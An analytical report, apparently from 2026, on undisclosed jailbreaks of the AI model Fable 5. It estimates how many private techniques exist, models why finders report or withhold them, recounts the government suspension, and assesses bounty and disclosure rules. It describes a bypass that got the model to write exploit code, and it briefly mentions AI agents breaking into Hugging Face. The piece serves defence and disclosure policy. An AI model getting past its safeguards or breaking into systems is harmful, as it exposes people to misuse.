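The 38 is the sum of the techniques each person holds, so it counts a technique twice if two people have found it. Suppose three groups hold 12, 10 and 8 techniques, a total of 30. If five techniques are each held by two groups and the rest by only one, there are 25 different techniques. Dividing the total by the average number of holders per technique (30/25, or 1.2) corrects for the double counting.

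Nobody has published the average number of holders per jailbreak technique. In Echo's software test, an average of 1.18 of the three AI models found each issue. Thousands of people who read the same forums should overlap more in what they find than three models do. A guess of two holders per technique, with a range of 1.2 to 5, reduces the middle estimate from 38 to 19.

Universal techniques need almost no correction. Outsiders found the flaws in RAND's private stockpile at a rate of 5.76% a year. At that rate, someone else would find fewer than 1% of universal techniques within eight weeks. A technique that defeats both the biology and the hacking classifiers should count once, as in FAR.AI's totals.

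Setting all the inputs to their low values, or all to their high values, gives a range too wide to be useful, and the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel. The usual way to combine independent errors in a product is to add the squares of their logarithms and take the square root, which gives the logarithm of the overall error. For any blocked output, the resulting range runs from about 31 times below the estimate to 22 times above it. For universal techniques, it runs from about 37 times below to 23 times above.

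| Private techniques for Fable 5, 31 August 2026 | Any blocked output | Universal, biology or hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Every input pushes the total down | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Low, with independent errors | 0.6 | 0.005 |
| Middle | 19 | 0.2 |
| High, with independent errors | 430 | 4.5 |
| Every input pushes the total up | 7,400 | 50 |

The 7,400 figure is almost certainly too high. It assumes both the largest crowd and the least overlap in what its members find, but a larger crowd would find the same techniques more often.

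If discoveries arrive at random, an average of 0.2 universal techniques means somebody would hold at least one about 18% of the time. Somebody would almost always hold one at the high estimate of 4.5, and almost never at the low estimate. The range is therefore too wide to determine whether anyone had a secret universal jailbreak of Fable 5 that day.

### A check against 0DIN's catalogue

The number can also be estimated from a private catalogue. 0DIN had 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 in June. About 89% of the reports in its catalogue are unpublished, so perhaps ten of the 11 were. If 0DIN's contributors are a tenth of all the people who hold unpublished techniques, and the rest hold them at the same rate, together they would hold 100. With two holders per technique, that is 50 distinct techniques, or about 40 if 0DIN had told Anthropic about its ten.

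The two routes give estimates of 19 and 50, which agree to within a factor of three. The second estimate depends on 0DIN's share, which nobody knows. The estimates would agree to within a factor of ten for any share above about 3%, but a share of 1% would raise the second to 500.

The agreement between the two routes is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they share some of their inputs. The 11 jailbreaks helped set the four-week lifetime in the main calculation, and both routes use the same guess of two holders. The routes also rely on evidence from different dates, since 0DIN ran its test before Anthropic added the classifier that blocks the technique Amazon reported.

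The 11 may not all be different techniques. An undated page on the model, 0DIN's *claude-fable-5*, lists three scans with 5,049 probes in total, of which 33 succeeded, or 11 per scan on average. The page also advertises a scanner with more than 400 attack probes, so a scan of 1,683 may try each one about four times. If Hall's 11 are successful attempts rather than distinct techniques, they could come from as few as three techniques, and the estimate would fall from 50 to about 13. But if the interrupted test had run in full and found 45, the estimate would be about 200, roughly ten times the middle value of the main calculation.

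This check is of little use for universal techniques. If none of the 11 was universal, and each universal technique had a 10% chance of being in the catalogue, there could still be up to 28 elsewhere, because the catalogue would miss all 28 about 5% of the time (0.9^28).

### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time from its low to its high value, and keeping the rest at their middle values, shows which one contributes most to the uncertainty:

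| Input changed | Any blocked output | Universal, biology or hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Search hours | 2 to 190 | 0.02 to 2 |
| Finds per hour | 4 to 115 | 0.02 to 1.3 |
| Share withheld | 4 to 35 | 0.04 to 0.4 |
| Average lifetime | 10 to 41 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Holders per technique | 8 to 32 | not varied |

Search hours affect the estimate most in both columns. Evidence on the share withheld is lacking, but raising it from the middle value can at most double the result, because it can't exceed 100%. If almost everyone reported what they found, the number of undisclosed jailbreaks could be much smaller than any of these figures.

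The most useful measurement would therefore be the number of hours outsiders spend trying to jailbreak one model. Knowing it would cut the ratio between the high and low ends of the range for any blocked output from about 700 to about 100. If the number were close to 50,000 hours, the range would be roughly 1.5 to 160 techniques.

Only the developer can measure this well. In its first bounty, Anthropic estimated hours from usage logs. It could do the same for ordinary accounts whose requests its classifiers refuse unusually often, after excluding known testers and people whose legitimate work triggers the classifiers. The result would be too low, because some people spread their attempts over many accounts and the most skilled may rarely trigger a refusal.

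For universal techniques, knowing how many hours experts spend would help more than knowing the total hours. Skill made a large difference even in FAR.AI's test of Grok 4.5, where 6% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the 500 that experts guided. The high value for Fable 5 assumes that experts account for 1% of outside hours. If they account for 10%, the rate would be 17 finds per 1,000 hours. With the other inputs at their middle values, the stock would then be about 13 universal techniques instead of 0.2.

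## Why finders report or withhold a jailbreak

The share of finders who keep a technique to themselves was a guess in the combined estimate, but we can work out what raises or lowers it. A finder who reports a technique gets some credit and possibly a reward, but risks the developer suing them or closing their account. Withholding it lets the finder use it, sell it or save it for a time when it would get more publicity, until someone else reports it or the developer changes the safeguards.

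### One more week of silence

A finder who waits can still report next week, so the choice comes down to what one more week is worth. Let R be the net value of reporting, g the net gain from a week of withholding, and h the chance that the technique loses its value during that week. Waiting brings in g and loses R with probability h, so a finder who wants the most money should report now if:

h × R > g

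Suppose a finder has a 50% chance of an $8,000 bounty, which is worth $4,000 on average. The finder values the credit at $1,000 and puts the legal and account risk of reporting at $500, so R is $4,500. Selling access to the technique would bring in $600 a week, less $100 for the risk of getting caught, so g is $500 a week.

Say there is a 5% chance each week that the developer blocks the technique without a report, and a 2% chance that somebody else reports or publishes it. Either would end the technique's value, so h is about 7%. Waiting another week costs 7% of $4,500, or $315, and brings in $500, so the finder waits. Suppose a good search tool then raises the chance that somebody else reports first from 2% to 10% a week. Waiting now costs 15% of $4,500, or $675, so the finder should report. Reporting becomes the better choice when h passes 500/4,500, or about 11%.

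A similar calculation applies to saving a technique for publicity. If announcing it in eight weeks would be worth $12,000, a 7% weekly risk of losing it leaves a 56% chance that it survives until then, for an expected value of $6,700. At 15% a week, the chance falls to 27% and the expected value to $3,300, which is less than the $4,500 from reporting today.

A developer can produce the same effect by changing its safeguards more often. In the example, raising the developer's chance of blocking the technique from 5% to 12% a week would lead the finder to report it even if nobody else ever found it. Frequent changes may matter most for universal jailbreaks, where rediscovery is probably slow. The rediscovery rate in RAND's study of a private stockpile was 5.76% a year, or about 0.1% a week, which is too low to worry someone withholding a jailbreak.

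A second finder who also stays silent threatens the first only as a competitor. Suppose other people find the technique at a rate of 8% a week. If 90% of them report it, h is 5% + 7.2%, or 12.2%, and our finder should report. If only half of them report it, h is 5% + 4%, or 9%, and our finder should wait. Each person who withholds makes withholding a little safer for the next, so the share withheld could settle at a high or a low level even with the same bounties.

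### Criminals, hobbyists, academics and firms

For **criminals**, R is close to zero. A person who sells access to jailbroken chatbots can't easily pass a bounty's identity checks, and reporting the jailbreak would end the business. Faster rediscovery shortens the time they can profit but gives them no reason to report. Their jailbreaks become known in other ways, because a forum seller needs a reputation and may boast of a new jailbreak within a day, as ZeroFox saw with Fable 5.

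**Hobbyists** often care more about credit than money, and they can get credit faster by posting. When OpenAI released its downloadable GPT-OSS models in August 2025, it also opened a $500,000 red-teaming challenge. According to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025), the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak on social media instead of submitting it privately. A technique that is posted no longer counts as undisclosed, just like one that is reported, but attackers learn of it at the same time as the developer. Under a non-disclosure agreement, these hobbyists would lose most of what they want. Others want to keep using the technique, like the Discord users who asked one another not to post prompts where they might be noticed.

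**Academics** need to publish, so few have reason to withhold a jailbreak permanently. They may withhold one for months while they finish a paper, which adds to the number of undisclosed jailbreaks unless they tell the developer first. They probably worry more about legal risk than hobbyists do, because they work under their own names and for universities that have lawyers.

**Testing firms** hired by a developer to attack its model are paid to report what they find and usually have no right to do anything else with it. Firms that sell tests to other customers can earn money from a technique for as long as it works. Hall, writing for 0DIN in June, called its 11 working jailbreaks of Fable 5 the "pre-disclosure baseline" and argued that the catalogue mattered more than any single jailbreak in the news. 0DIN offers its finds to the affected vendors, so it is not hoarding in the ordinary sense,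 but an unfixed technique is worth more to a scanning business than a fixed one.

**Rival developers** have mixed motives. A jailbreak that works on a competitor's model may also work on their own, and then the easiest course is to fix their own and say nothing. They may also benefit from a competitor's embarrassment. Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass of Fable 5, develops its own models, but it has also invested heavily in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so it had much to lose from the suspension.

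**Government** testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute look for jailbreaks so that developers can fix them, but an intelligence agency might want to use one. Developers offer the US government early access, so it can often get the model itself and then gains little from a jailbreak. A foreign agency that cannot get Mythos 5 has more use for a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it loses no bounty by keeping it secret.

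### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency submits a flaw if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The NSA, as secretariat, notifies the other agencies, and any agency with a stake in the outcome can argue for disclosing the flaw or withholding it. If they disagree, a board that includes the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, the CIA and the NSA tries to reach a consensus, and votes if it can't.

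The charter tells the board to weigh how many people rely on the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how useful the flaw is to spies or the police, and how likely somebody else is to find it. The last factor is the rediscovery rate, and a high rate favors disclosure. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency should normally tell the maker within seven business days. If it chooses secrecy, it reviews the flaw a year later. The charter excludes flaws the government obtained under a non-disclosure agreement, which could include some it buys from brokers. The government's first public report on the process gave 39 disclosures for 2023, but no figure for the flaws it kept.

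No public document appears to extend this process to jailbreaks. The charter predates chatbots. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and it excludes the misuse of features a device already has. A lawyer could argue that a jailbreak is such misuse, because the user doesn't break into anything and the model does something it could already do.

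Even if the process did cover jailbreaks, most would have stopped working before their first annual review, since 0DIN's tests implied average lifetimes of 4 to 17 weeks. An agency could therefore withhold a jailbreak for its whole useful life and have to justify the decision only once.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The most prominent jailbreak report did not go through any established process. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to CNAS, US officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it, though Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

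The Commerce Department's directive, which reached Anthropic on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. CNAS writes that the United States had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an executive order on AI security. Its section on new models stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing one.

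The administration argued that the jailbreak was severe largely on the basis of who had reported it, a source it described as a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, the administration acted because Anthropic had not immediately fixed the jailbreak and disabled access to the model. The letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the security concern, and the government does not appear to have published its evidence since.

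Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were few, minor and already known. In its comparison with other models, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code. The company also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product, no leading developer could release a new model.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, sided with Anthropic after reading the government's report. Anthropic had given her a copy but, she said, was not paying her. According to her account, quoted in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* (Willison, 2026), the researchers used code with publicly catalogued flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 helped repair the code, and after much manual work the researchers had scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and argues that Anthropic could not remove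 the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

Anthropic's argument is stronger on the published evidence. Anyone with access to the other models can repeat its comparison, and nobody has produced a harmful result that only Fable 5 could give. But the demonstration used easy flaws, so it doesn't show what the same method would have achieved on the hard ones that were the reason for Fable 5's safeguards. Officials had grounds to ask quickly for a test on hard flaws, but withdrawing the model from every customer in the world while they waited for the result is much harder to justify.

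Personal friction seems to have played a part too. Willison quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the dispute might end once "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Anthropic's security staff went to Washington for talks with the Commerce Department. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic of "significant progress" in the negotiations, and that the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again.

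The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned the next day. The Commerce Department had suspended the model, but Anthropic says that researchers at the department's own AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

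The episode changes R for a finder, who may now have to consider that reporting a jailbreak could lead to a widely used model being taken offline, perhaps one they depend on for their own work.

### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

On 24 July 2026, six weeks after the suspension, the well-known finder Pliny the Liberator said he was withholding a universal jailbreak because he feared that releasing it would lead to more model bans.

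There is no sign that Pliny has since released the technique, that a developer has confirmed it or that anyone else has reproduced it. Anthropic's September statement about critical jailbreaks doesn't settle the matter, since it might not cover a technique that one person keeps secret.

There are reasons to doubt the claim. Pliny also claimed the jailbreak of Fable 5 that SecurityWeek covered in June and Anthropic disputed. Announcing an unpublished jailbreak also earns some of the credit that publishing it would, without letting anyone check the work. But Pliny had spent years publishing jailbreaks on or near launch day, so publicly withholding one was a change of habit that needs explaining, and the explanation he gave is believable.

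Suppose the finder in the worked example expects a 10% chance that a report leads to a ban, and would pay $20,000 to avoid one. That lowers the value of reporting by $2,000, so R falls from $4,500 to $2,500. Even with the faster rediscovery that had made reporting the better choice, a week's delay now risks only 15% of $2,500, or $375, for a gain of $500, so the finder again chooses to wait.

Pliny's stated fear was about publishing, but reporting privately to the developer may not avoid the problem. In the June settlement, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly when it identifies significant jailbreaks. A finder who trusts Anthropic but fears the Commerce Department can no longer assume that a serious report will stay with Anthropic.

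A ban is not automatic, however. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the vulnerability-disclosure project disclose.io, contrasts Fable 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in Sol, some of which worked for long tasks that the model carried out by itself. This was a more serious finding than Amazon's, yet the White House cleared Sol for wider release on 8 July and OpenAI launched it the next day. One important difference is that the institute was testing by arrangement before the launch, and OpenAI could block the specific attacks first. But the executive branch made both decisions at its own discretion, and finders have no rule for predicting what will happen after they report a jailbreak.

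Severe reactions can also lead to more reports. After the suspension, Anthropic had a strong reason to want to hear about jailbreaks before the government did, and it opened the HackerOne programme for Fable 5 on the day the controls were lifted. The reaction may have changed where people report, too. A rival that wants to harm a developer now knows that reporting a jailbreak to the government can do more damage than reporting it to the developer.

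So far, the evidence that official reactions discourage reporting is mainly Pliny's statement. Finding out whether many others made the same decision would require monthly counts of reports from before and after 12 June, on models that people were attacking throughout. Developers and bounty platforms have those counts but don't appear to have published them.

### Legal and technical safe harbour

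Finding a jailbreak can itself break a developer's rules, whether or not the finder reports it. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use forbade users to bypass its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy, which has since been updated, forbade jailbreaking without prior authorisation. Bounty programmes give permission, but only for the models and topics they cover. Someone who accidentally finds a biology jailbreak while taking part in a hacking bounty may not clearly have had permission to do so, even if the finding is valuable.

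In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* (2024), the AI researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. The legal part would protect researchers who follow the developer's disclosure policy and take reasonable steps to report responsibly. As an example of the legal risk, the paper cites OpenAI's response to the *New York Times* copyright lawsuit, in which the company alleged that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking. The technical part would protect researchers' accounts, because a developer that promises not to sue can still suspend anyone whose prompts look like an attack.

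Finders probably worry more often about losing an account than about being sued. Lawsuits against jailbreakers are rare, but automated systems suspend accounts regardless of why somebody sent a prompt. A researcher suspended halfway through a project can lose months of work.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), a summary of the group's later work, adds that a broad reading of common contract terms can forbid research methods. A ban on "automatic data collection", for example, could cover a script that sends a model a thousand test prompts. Under the proposed safe harbour, a developer would promise not to take legal action against a researcher without evidence that they had broken its rules of engagement. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. It matters most to people with no contract, because staff and hired testers already have permission.

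In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre compares AI with software, where Google alone had paid researchers $12 million in a year for reporting flaws. He argues that for most flaws in AI models, finders had neither comparable payment nor legal protection, although OpenAI and Anthropic had started to offer bounties. Both companies have since expanded their programmes.

A developer's promise doesn't bind a prosecutor or another company, and US law on unauthorised access is still changing. *Policy Pulse* describes an appeal in which Amazon is trying to stop the AI company Perplexity from letting an AI agent log in to Amazon with a customer's own password. The question is whether the customer's permission is enough when Amazon objects. A ruling for Amazon could create new risks for researchers who use agents to run their tests. Under the June executive order, the Attorney General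 must also prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Testing a chatbot is very different from that, but a researcher who wants to prove that a hacking jailbreak is serious may be tempted to try its output on a real system.

In the model, safe harbour raises R by removing a cost, which was $500 in the first example. That raises R to $5,000 and lowers the point at which the finder reports from 11% to 10% a week, which will change few decisions. Criminals would ignore safe harbour, but the difference could be much larger for an academic who thinks they could lose their account or get a letter from a company's lawyers for reporting.

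### Reporting to more than one company

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, but a report usually goes to one company. *Position* (Longpre et al., 2025) therefore proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected. A finder would then fill in one form instead of dealing with half a dozen programmes, each with its own rules.

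One such channel is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports of software flaws to the companies concerned and receives funding from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In March and April 2025 it sent seven AI companies two jailbreaks that worked on most of the leading chatbots. The centre's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) records a statement only from DeepSeek, which classed the finding as a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. It records that the centre had received no statement from the other six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The centre published a description of both jailbreaks on 25 April, 50 days after notifying the first companies and 17 days after notifying X.

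One of the two jailbreaks may still have worked more than a year and a half after it was reported. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item of 5 December, relays a security researcher's complaint that Anthropic had marked the jailbreak as resolved. The researcher says that the same prompts still worked on Claude when retried shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, and that Anthropic did not answer further messages. This is one person's account of a jailbreak that the centre rated as low in severity. If it is accurate, the finder did everything that advocates of disclosure recommend and got little for it. That would discourage the next report more than any change in the law could offset.

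A newer proposal would create a dedicated body, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. According to SANS, a security training organisation, an Nvidia-led coalition of more than 120 organisations has asked for comments on the proposal. The exchange would collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses, warn the parties affected and use repeated failures to develop common safeguards. The coalition announced itself after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, so its focus is wider than jailbreaks.

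The US government's new clearinghouse is narrower. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with the NSA, CISA and companies that chose to join. Its job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute patches. The order does not mention jailbreaks. Anthropic has promised to take part, and has separately promised to notify the government about jailbreaks. *Policy Pulse* reports that in early July, the week of the deadline, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, warned that the result might be a body that "looks like a clearinghouse, but functions like a committee". HackerOne's business is handling vulnerability reports, so it has an interest in how the government does it, but the warning is fair given that the body had a month to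 organise itself.

CNAS proposes a standing process, run by CAISI and the NSA, that would come closer to what a jailbreak finder needs. The agencies would reproduce each new jailbreak they receive and try variants on models from across the industry. They would then grade its severity, share the result within the government and decide what to make public. The grade would determine the government's response, which could range from asking for a patch to cutting off public access. The agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. This process would probably have handled Amazon's report better, because the agencies would have tested the technique on other models before the government acted. It would also give a worried finder some idea of what to expect after reporting.

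### Whether sharing spreads the technique

One objection to all these schemes is that every additional recipient might leak the technique. CNAS itself counts a jailbreak's spread as one of four measures of how dangerous it is. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a technique before the fixes are ready, the chance of a leak is 7% when it is shared with seven companies and 70% when it is shared with 120 organisations.

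The reply is that silence has risks too. If only one of seven affected companies knows about a technique, the other six companies' models stay open to anyone who finds it independently. If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding it each week, and the other companies would take eight weeks to find it themselves, the chance that an outsider finds it first is 57%. That is far above the 6% risk added by telling six more companies, so the reply is convincing for common jailbreaks.

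The case for telling other companies is weaker for rare jailbreaks. At the rediscovery rate in RAND's stockpile, the chance that someone else finds the same jailbreak within eight weeks is under 1%. Telling six more companies would then create more risk than it removed, unless somebody was already using the technique. Universal jailbreaks of the best-defended models are the most likely to be this rare, and they are also the ones governments most want to hear about.

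A central body could reduce the danger by testing a technique itself and giving the details only to companies whose models fail. The other companies would learn only that their models had passed. CNAS's process would allow this because it includes testing across the industry. But it would also give a steady supply of working jailbreaks to the NSA, which collects intelligence as well as protecting government systems, and the proposal doesn't require the agencies to pass a jailbreak on to the developer. Without that requirement, the agencies might keep secret a jailbreak that a finder had reported in good faith.

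## Bounty rules that bring reports in sooner

A developer has little control over how often outsiders find the same jailbreak, but it writes the rules of its own bounty. Those rules determine who can claim a reward, for what, and what they give up in return, so they largely set how much reporting is worth to a finder.

### What the current programmes reward

Under its May 2026 policy, Anthropic's main public bounty on HackerOne covers only flaws in the company's code and infrastructure, and Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks instead. A separate HackerOne programme accepts jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking, and anyone can submit one, but Anthropic mentioned no reward when it announced the programme.

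Anthropic pays selected participants for biology jailbreaks through a bounty program. It offered up to $15,000 in 2024 (*Model safety bug bounty*) and $25,000 in 2025 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the maximum at $35,000.

When OpenAI made its biology bounty a continuing private programme in July 2026, it doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. It may also pay smaller amounts for partial successes, but it hasn't published a scale.

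| Programme | Who may enter | What qualifies | Reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | One technique that gets answers to a fixed set of questions | Up to $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Anyone | Hacking jailbreaks | None stated | No non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | One technique that defeats a fixed biology test | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
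| 0DIN | Outside researchers | A jailbreak that works on at least two categories of prohibited content | Varies with severity | When 0DIN judges that the flaw no longer matters |

Two other programmes exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, mainly for cases where an attacker hijacks an AI agent or an agent does something harmful. It pays up to $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products, but nothing for getting a model to produce prohibited content.

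In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic offered money for universal jailbreaks. Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security flaws, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no bounty programme. OpenAI has since started paying, but for most other models, someone who finds a jailbreak would still have to go to a third party such as 0DIN to be paid.

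OpenAI pays much more for exceptional critical security flaws than for jailbreaks, but its usual base payment for a critical flaw in a core product is at most $30,000, which is less than it offers for a universal biology jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reports an earlier rise in the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that bonuses added in November 2026 can bring the total to $172,000.

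When it launched its first bounty in 2023, OpenAI said it treated the two differently because model safety issues were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. That is true of the underlying weakness, but a developer can still block a technique and test whether the block works. The biology bounty shows that OpenAI now considers some of these reports worth paying for.

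These rewards are worth far more per hour to an expert than to a typical searcher. In the seven searches of Anthropic's safeguards, participants found one universal jailbreak for roughly every 3,850 hours of work. At that rate, a $35,000 reward comes to about $9 an hour. An expert who needs six hours to find one would earn more than $5,800 an hour.

### Few awards and low pay

The forum post criticises the AI companies' bounties as too narrow and unambitious. According to the post, OpenAI's programme had rewarded only six reports since July 2025, and its average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum.

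Both figures describe the Safety Bug Bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, so they don't show how often or how much OpenAI pays for jailbreaks. The start date also conflicts with OpenAI's announcement, which gives the launch date as 25 March 2026. The post lists the biology reward as $25,000, so it probably predates 9 July, when OpenAI raised the reward. If so, the six awards came from at most three and a half months of public operation, which is less damning than six in a year.

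The author thinks the most likely explanation for the low numbers is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. The author also suggests that too few people knew about the programme, or that OpenAI was interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or rejected, or why. The same criticism applies to the biology bounties, whose results are secret. Publishing a short description of each decision, without the prompts, would let finders judge their chances before they spend weeks on a search.

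### Open or invited entry

Anthropic made its 2025 bounty invitation-only so it could respond to submissions quickly. Participants were attacking safeguards it had not yet released, and quick feedback makes them more productive. Choosing participants also lets a developer check who is working on biology questions.

These are good reasons to select people who will search for new jailbreaks, but they are much weaker when somebody already has one that works. Suppose a finder has a universal technique worth $50,000 under OpenAI's rules, but must first apply. If acceptance takes three weeks and the technique has a 7% chance of losing its value each week, it has about a 20% chance of being worthless by then. If OpenAI accepts half of such applicants, the expected reward is 50% × 80% × $50,000, or about $20,000. A rejected applicant keeps the technique and cannot sell it to the company that could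 fix it.

OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. Some capable people, such as the Melbourne lawyer who topped Gray Swan's early rankings, will have little to put on the form. A developer could keep invitation-only searches for unreleased systems and also let anyone submit a finished jailbreak for a reward. Anthropic already lets anyone submit hacking jailbreaks, but it doesn't state a payment.

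Rules on authorship also affect how soon reports come in. Anthropic's main bounty requires people who submit work to be its rightful authors. Since May 2025, Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal biology jailbreaks that people find on social media and other public platforms, though it did not promise to pay for them.

Paying people who report someone else's jailbreak could uncover techniques that circulate in small groups. If one person knows a technique and has a 2% chance of reporting it each week, the chance of a report within eight weeks is 15%. If ten people know it and decide independently, the chance is 80%. Such a reward might also encourage people to steal one another's work. Groups would probably share less, which would be useful because fewer people could misuse each technique.

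### Paying only the first finder

Anthropic's main bounty pays only the first person who reports a flaw in enough detail to reproduce it. This rule is standard for software and encourages people to report quickly, but it also lowers the expected reward for anyone who thinks somebody else may have already reported the flaw. If the chance of that is 30%, an $8,000 bounty is worth $5,600 on average. Paying second finders half, as 0DIN does for low-severity jailbreaks, raises the average to $6,800.

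In return, the developer gets the overlap counts that the capture–recapture estimates need. In the invented programme with 100 reports of 50 techniques, people reported 30 techniques once, ten twice and ten an average of five times. At $1,000 for each first report, the programme pays $50,000. Under 0DIN's scale of 50% for the second finder and 20% for the third, it pays another $10,000 for second reports and $2,000 for third ones. This adds 24% to the cost, which is modest for a rough estimate of how many techniques are still unreported.

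But duplicate payments encourage fraud. One finder can give the technique to two friends and turn $1,000 into $1,700, and the copied reports make techniques look easier to find than they are. 0DIN's rule for more serious jailbreaks removes that profit by splitting one bounty among everyone who reports within seven days. A finder with two accounts can still cheat by claiming two-thirds of a bounty that they should have split equally with one rival.

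A developer also has to decide what counts as a duplicate. Anthropic pays one bounty for several flaws that share an underlying cause, which resembles counting jailbreaks by technique. It also warns that it will probably close certain reports about its coding tool as duplicates if work already under way will fix the flaws. The same practice would discourage jailbreak reports, because a developer is nearly always working on better classifiers and a finder can't check whether the planned version would have blocked their technique.

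### Partial finds and success rates

Most of the large rewards are for universal jailbreaks, so a finder who gets answers to four questions out of five may earn nothing. In the later searches under Anthropic's bounties, people found 13 high-risk techniques against its oldest classifiers, but only four of the techniques got answers to all eight questions. Under a strict all-or-nothing rule, the other nine would have earned no reward.

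An all-or-nothing rule also gives a finder a reason to keep quiet while trying to improve the technique. Suppose a finder has a technique that gets answers to four of five questions, and has a 20% chance of extending it to the fifth. Reporting now earns nothing, while continuing in secret is worth 20% × $50,000, or $10,000. If the developer instead pays $5,000 for the partial technique and promises the remaining $45,000 if the same person completes it, reporting at once is worth $5,000 + 20% × $45,000, or $14,000. The promise matters as much as the interim payment, because without it the finder would give up a chance at the main prize by reporting early. The developer would also have to let the finder keep testing against the old safeguards, since a fix for the partial technique might block the complete one.

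For the public challenge of February 2025, HackerOne describes two prizes, $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak to pass all eight levels and $10,000 for the first person to pass them with different jailbreaks. Anthropic paid four teams a total of $55,000, which was $25,000 more than the two prizes combined. Discretionary payments like these go to people who have already taken part, so a published payment scale would do more to persuade someone who is still deciding whether to report.

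A required success rate can exclude useful reports in the same way. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires a success rate of at least 50%, but only for attacks in which hidden text hijacks somebody else's agent. The forum post treats this as a general rule and objects that one success may be all an attacker needs.

The objection would still hold for jailbreaks. A prompt that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts. On a well-monitored service, though, a failed attempt can lose the attacker their account. If the chance of that is 20% per failure, a technique with a 10% success rate works before the account is lost only 36% of the time, compared with 83% for one with a 50% success rate. A less reliable technique is therefore less dangerous but far from harmless. Paying in proportion to the success rate would reflect this better than a cutoff.

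### Confidentiality and deadlines

A non-disclosure agreement keeps a dangerous technique away from attackers, but it also denies the finder credit and everyone else information. OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 bounty, for example, could stop a participant from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's policy for ordinary software flaws handles this better. It asks finders not to disclose even the existence of a flaw until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may, but it promises never to restrict them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations.

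Neither that policy nor the biology bounties appear to set a date after which a finder may publish. Such deadlines are common in software, where the finder gives the maker a fixed time to repair a flaw and then publishes the details. This puts pressure on the maker and guarantees the finder some credit.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the deadlines Anthropic gives other companies when it finds flaws in their software. For reports from 1 January 2027, the limit falls from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest. If a software maker doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to go to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Anthropic says it made these changes because AI models increasingly find the same flaws as one another, so a flaw no longer stays private for months.

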